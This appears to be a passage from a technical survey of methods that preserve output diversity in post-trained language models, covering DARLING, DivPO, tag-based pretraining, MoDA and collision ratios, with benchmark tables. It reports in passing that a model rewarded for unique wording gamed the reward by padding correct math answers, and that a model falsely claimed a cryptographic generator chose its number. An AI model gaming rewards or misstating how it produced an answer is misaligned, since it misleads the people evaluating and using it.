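If the reward is quality alone, A gains the most. If it is quality multiplied by diversity, C gains the most, although it is the weakest of the three real jokes. The gibberish still scores low, because multiplying its quality score of 0.1 by a diversity of at most 1 cannot raise it. Adding the two scores is less safe, because high diversity can then make up for low quality. If diversity had three times the weight of quality, the gibberish would score 3.1 and the better bug joke 2.9.

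A sum with a sensible weight avoids this problem. When Li and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and added them, the results were almost as good as when they multiplied them. The main advantage of multiplying is that nobody has to choose a weight.

Multiplication protects against nonsense only if the quality scores are positive. Reward model scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so all four answers could have negative scores. Multiplying a copy's score of −3 by 2/3 would then raise its reward to −2. Unlike ordinary RLHF, DARLING is therefore sensitive to a constant added to every score.

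### Results on open-ended prompts

Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged those on EQ-Bench, a creative writing test that rates models on an Elo scale. The last column shows the number of answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite varied answers.

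| Model | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the smaller model's quality scores but removed more than half of its distinct answers. DARLING kept them all and scored higher on quality.

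Part of DARLING's quality gain comes from leaving out a step in GRPO, which normally divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group and so magnifies noise when the scores are close together. Without this step, GRPO reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts, which reduces DARLING's lead to 2.6 and 0.7 points. The gain in diversity hardly changes, since GRPO without the step still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, DARLING scored 31.1% and ordinary GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

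The diversity scores are not fully independent of the training either. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers with its own classifier, but that classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's, so the two may make the same mistakes.

The paper gives no average answer lengths, but both kinds of training probably lengthened answers. AlpacaEval's length correction lowered GRPO's win rate by 8.3 points, from 57.0%, and DARLING's by 10.2 points, from 65.3%, while the original model lost less than a point. The printed examples also suggest that DARLING lengthened answers. Asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, and told that no reasoning was needed, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but each reply was 29 to 60 words of sales talk. Asked to pick a number, it gave three different numbers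 in four replies, and in three of those replies it claimed, without basis, that a cryptographically strong random number generator had produced the number. The paper prints no GRPO replies to these prompts, so the padding could come from the reward model rather than the diversity term.

### Different routes to a correct answer

In mathematics the quality reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the product is 0 for every wrong answer, however original. Li and colleagues trained a second classifier on labels from Llama 3.3 70B to recognise different solution strategies, and applied DARLING to two Qwen3 base models.

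On four sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.9% on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after GRPO. It solved 61.0% at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% after GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain over 128 attempts was 10.2 points. Its gain on a single attempt was 1.9 points according to the text, but the scores for the individual problem sets give an average gain of 3.9.

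Rewarding varied wording takes less compute than using the classifier, but it failed on these problems. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with the share of four-token sequences that appear in no other answer, accuracy on a single attempt fell to 22.5%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to add text after its solution, such as remarks on how hard the problem was or what it had gained from solving it. Multiplying the quality and diversity rewards does not prevent this, because the answer is still correct and earns the full quality reward.

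Comparing answers by meaning takes more work. Eight answers to a prompt make 28 pairs to compare, and each new kind of task may need its own labelled pairs and classifier.

### Choosing rare answers for DPO

DPO learns from pairs, so developers can also encourage variety through their choice of pairs. A common method samples a pool of answers to each prompt and pairs the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses pairs differently. Its method, DivPO, uses the rarest of the high-reward answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-reward answers as the rejected one. A threshold ρ, set as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest reward in the pool, determines which answers count as high or low. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers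 that score at least 7 are high and those that score at most 3 are low. When ρ is 0, DivPO is the same as the common method, and when ρ is 50%, every answer counts as high or low.

Gibberish with a low reward therefore can't be the preferred answer, however rare it is. But the threshold is relative to the pool, so if all the answers to a prompt are poor, DivPO still picks one of them as the preferred answer.

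Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, infrequent words, and a larger language model's choice. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. They counted the distinct values of each attribute in 10,000 outputs and divided by the number of valid outputs. The DPO and DivPO models in the table sampled new answers throughout training.

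| Model | Different values, average of three attributes | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DivPO's personas contained more than six times as many different values as DPO's. The abstract describes them as 45.6% more diverse, but that figure is the difference between the two methods in percentage points. The task is a weak test of quality because the training reward checked only the format, so an invented city would have passed.

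In a second task, the model listed five words that could feature in a story with a given title, and a learned reward model scored the answers for quality. With ρ at 30% and rarity measured by probability, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower average reward. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this measure favours unusual words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DivPO's lists included "perspicacious" and "inscrutable".

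Much of the gain disappeared in complete stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's word lists to the original Llama, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories per title. The stories from DivPO's lists had 814 different words per title, 15% more than the 708 from DPO's lists. Stories from the lists Llama wrote before any further training had 766.

DivPO also did less well in Li and colleagues' comparison on the smaller Llama model. It gave 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as GRPO, but its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.5%, below GRPO's 48.7%. That comparison mixes the effect of the diversity rule with the difference between DPO and GRPO. DivPO's main computational burden is sampling, since the word-list task used 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles.

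### Keeping the subject matter of pretraining

Karouzos and colleagues found that some lineages of Olmo 3 had lost most of their variety before preference tuning began. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address that earlier loss in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They separate what the model writes about from how it writes. They argue that SFT should change how the model writes, but that it also narrows the model's subjects to those covered by the SFT examples.

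The method adds short tags to the pretraining text, such as a topic, a location or the people involved. A language model writes these tags for each passage, and the new model learns to produce them before the passage. In SFT, every example answer also has tags in front of it, but the loss excludes them. SFT therefore teaches the model how to answer given the tags, with almost no direct pressure on which tags it chooses. The finished model first samples tags and then writes an answer to fit them.

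Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and prompted them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model gave each story one-word labels for attributes such as its location, genre and main character. The table gives the average entropy of these labels, which is higher when the stories are spread more evenly over more labels.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
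| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tags in both stages | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, without tags at the time of writing | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, the tags closed 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. This is the paper's headline figure and its best result, as the same calculation gives 73% and 56% for the smaller models. The last row supports the proposed explanation, because most or all of the gain disappears when the model writes without choosing tags first.

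Performance on other tasks barely changed. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. A model judge rated its stories about as highly as the less varied ones produced after ordinary SFT. Even the largest model was small, though, and one of the printed stories opens clumsily, with a soaring crime rate and a sudden decline in "the medical field".

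In a controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the data. With tags, it depended much less on the data.

Adopting the method takes a lot of compute because it has to start in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added tags only at the SFT stage, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Tagging the corpus took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, while pretraining the largest model took two days on the same hardware, although larger models could reuse the tags. The experiments also end with SFT, so nobody yet knows whether the diversity would last through DPO or reinforcement learning.

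### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA, which lets the user switch variety on or off. During training, the same model receives six copies of a prompt, each with a different system instruction such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a reward for differing from the other five. The role numbers have no meaning at first, and the model learns during training how the roles should differ. The finished model gives a varied set of answers when given the role numbers and answers in its usual way without them.

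The diversity score depends on an answer's closest neighbour:

d(y_i) = the smallest value of (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))/2 over all j other than i

where e_i is the embedding of answer i. In the joke example, the two versions of the bug joke would both score close to 0, whereas DARLING gives each of them 2/3.

To exclude nonsense, MoDA has a quality gate. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is

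τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

where the three values are the lowest, highest and mean of those scores. An answer below τ gets no diversity reward. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, so an answer somewhat worse than the original model's average can still earn the full diversity reward. All answers also get a separate quality reward, and there are penalties for excessive length, for replying in the wrong language and for mentioning the role.

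The tests used Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode. On four sets of prompts about science and creative writing, MoDA raised embedding-based diversity by 155.5% over the original model. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points, and was 7.0 points higher than with DivPO. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model with role numbers named 40 different shades, while the original named 18.

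The reward uses sentence embeddings, so a large rise in embedding-based diversity partly measures how well the model learned its training objective. Much of the gain in accuracy may also come from ordinary reinforcement learning for quality, since comparing MoDA with the original model doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the diversity reward. The switch requires developers to score five reference answers for every training prompt, and the user or application to send a separate request for each role.

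### How much variety is right

DARLING, DivPO and MoDA all favour answers that differ more from the rest, and none of them sets a limit on how much variety to aim for. That suits a list of ideas but may not suit a simulation of people. In a real group of 10,000, many people share a first name or a city of birth, so the most varied set of personas is not necessarily the most realistic.

The collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues use gives developers a target taken from human data. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability C by the human one:

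R = C(model)/C(people), where C = Σ p(a)²

and p(a) is the probability of answer a. A ratio above 1 means less variety than people have. Here is an invented survey question with three possible answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.665 | 1.75 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 1 |

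Model B's answers vary by the right amount, but the opinions in them are wrong. Because a ratio of 1 measures only diversity, checking a simulation of public opinion also requires comparing the answers themselves.

Programs are rarely identical, so Skobelev and colleagues replace exact matches with a similarity score based on how many edits turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. On code, some of their models' ratios started below 1 and others started above it. Supervised training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 on both code and surveys.

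The low ratios on code may not reflect useful variety. The human programs were accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to be readable as code, so some of their extra variety may have come from different mistakes. Shypula and colleagues' test of quality would help check this.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have roughly the right diversity:

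|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people‖model)

SFT on human answers minimises this KL divergence plus a constant, so with enough data and a good fit the gap should close. A low KL divergence is a strong guarantee of similar diversity for a survey question but a weak one for open-ended writing. If people's answers are as varied as 100 equally likely choices, C is 0.01, but a KL divergence of only 0.01 would still allow the model's C to reach 0.11, equivalent to about nine equally likely choices.

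SFT may move a model towards the variety of its training data, which would explain both this result and Springer and colleagues' finding that more SFT examples made a model less varied. The surveys contain answers from many different people, while the general instruction data covered a narrower range of subjects than pretraining did. A developer who wants human levels of variety therefore needs many human answers to the same prompts, which are costly to collect. Those answers are also a standard only for the population that gave them.

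The evaluations of DARLING, DivPO, MoDA and the tagging method did not compare the models' variety with that of people or test for toxicity. The lack of toxicity tests matters because greater variety can raise expected maximum toxicity. The tagging method also deliberately preserves the range of subjects in web text, some of which is abusive.
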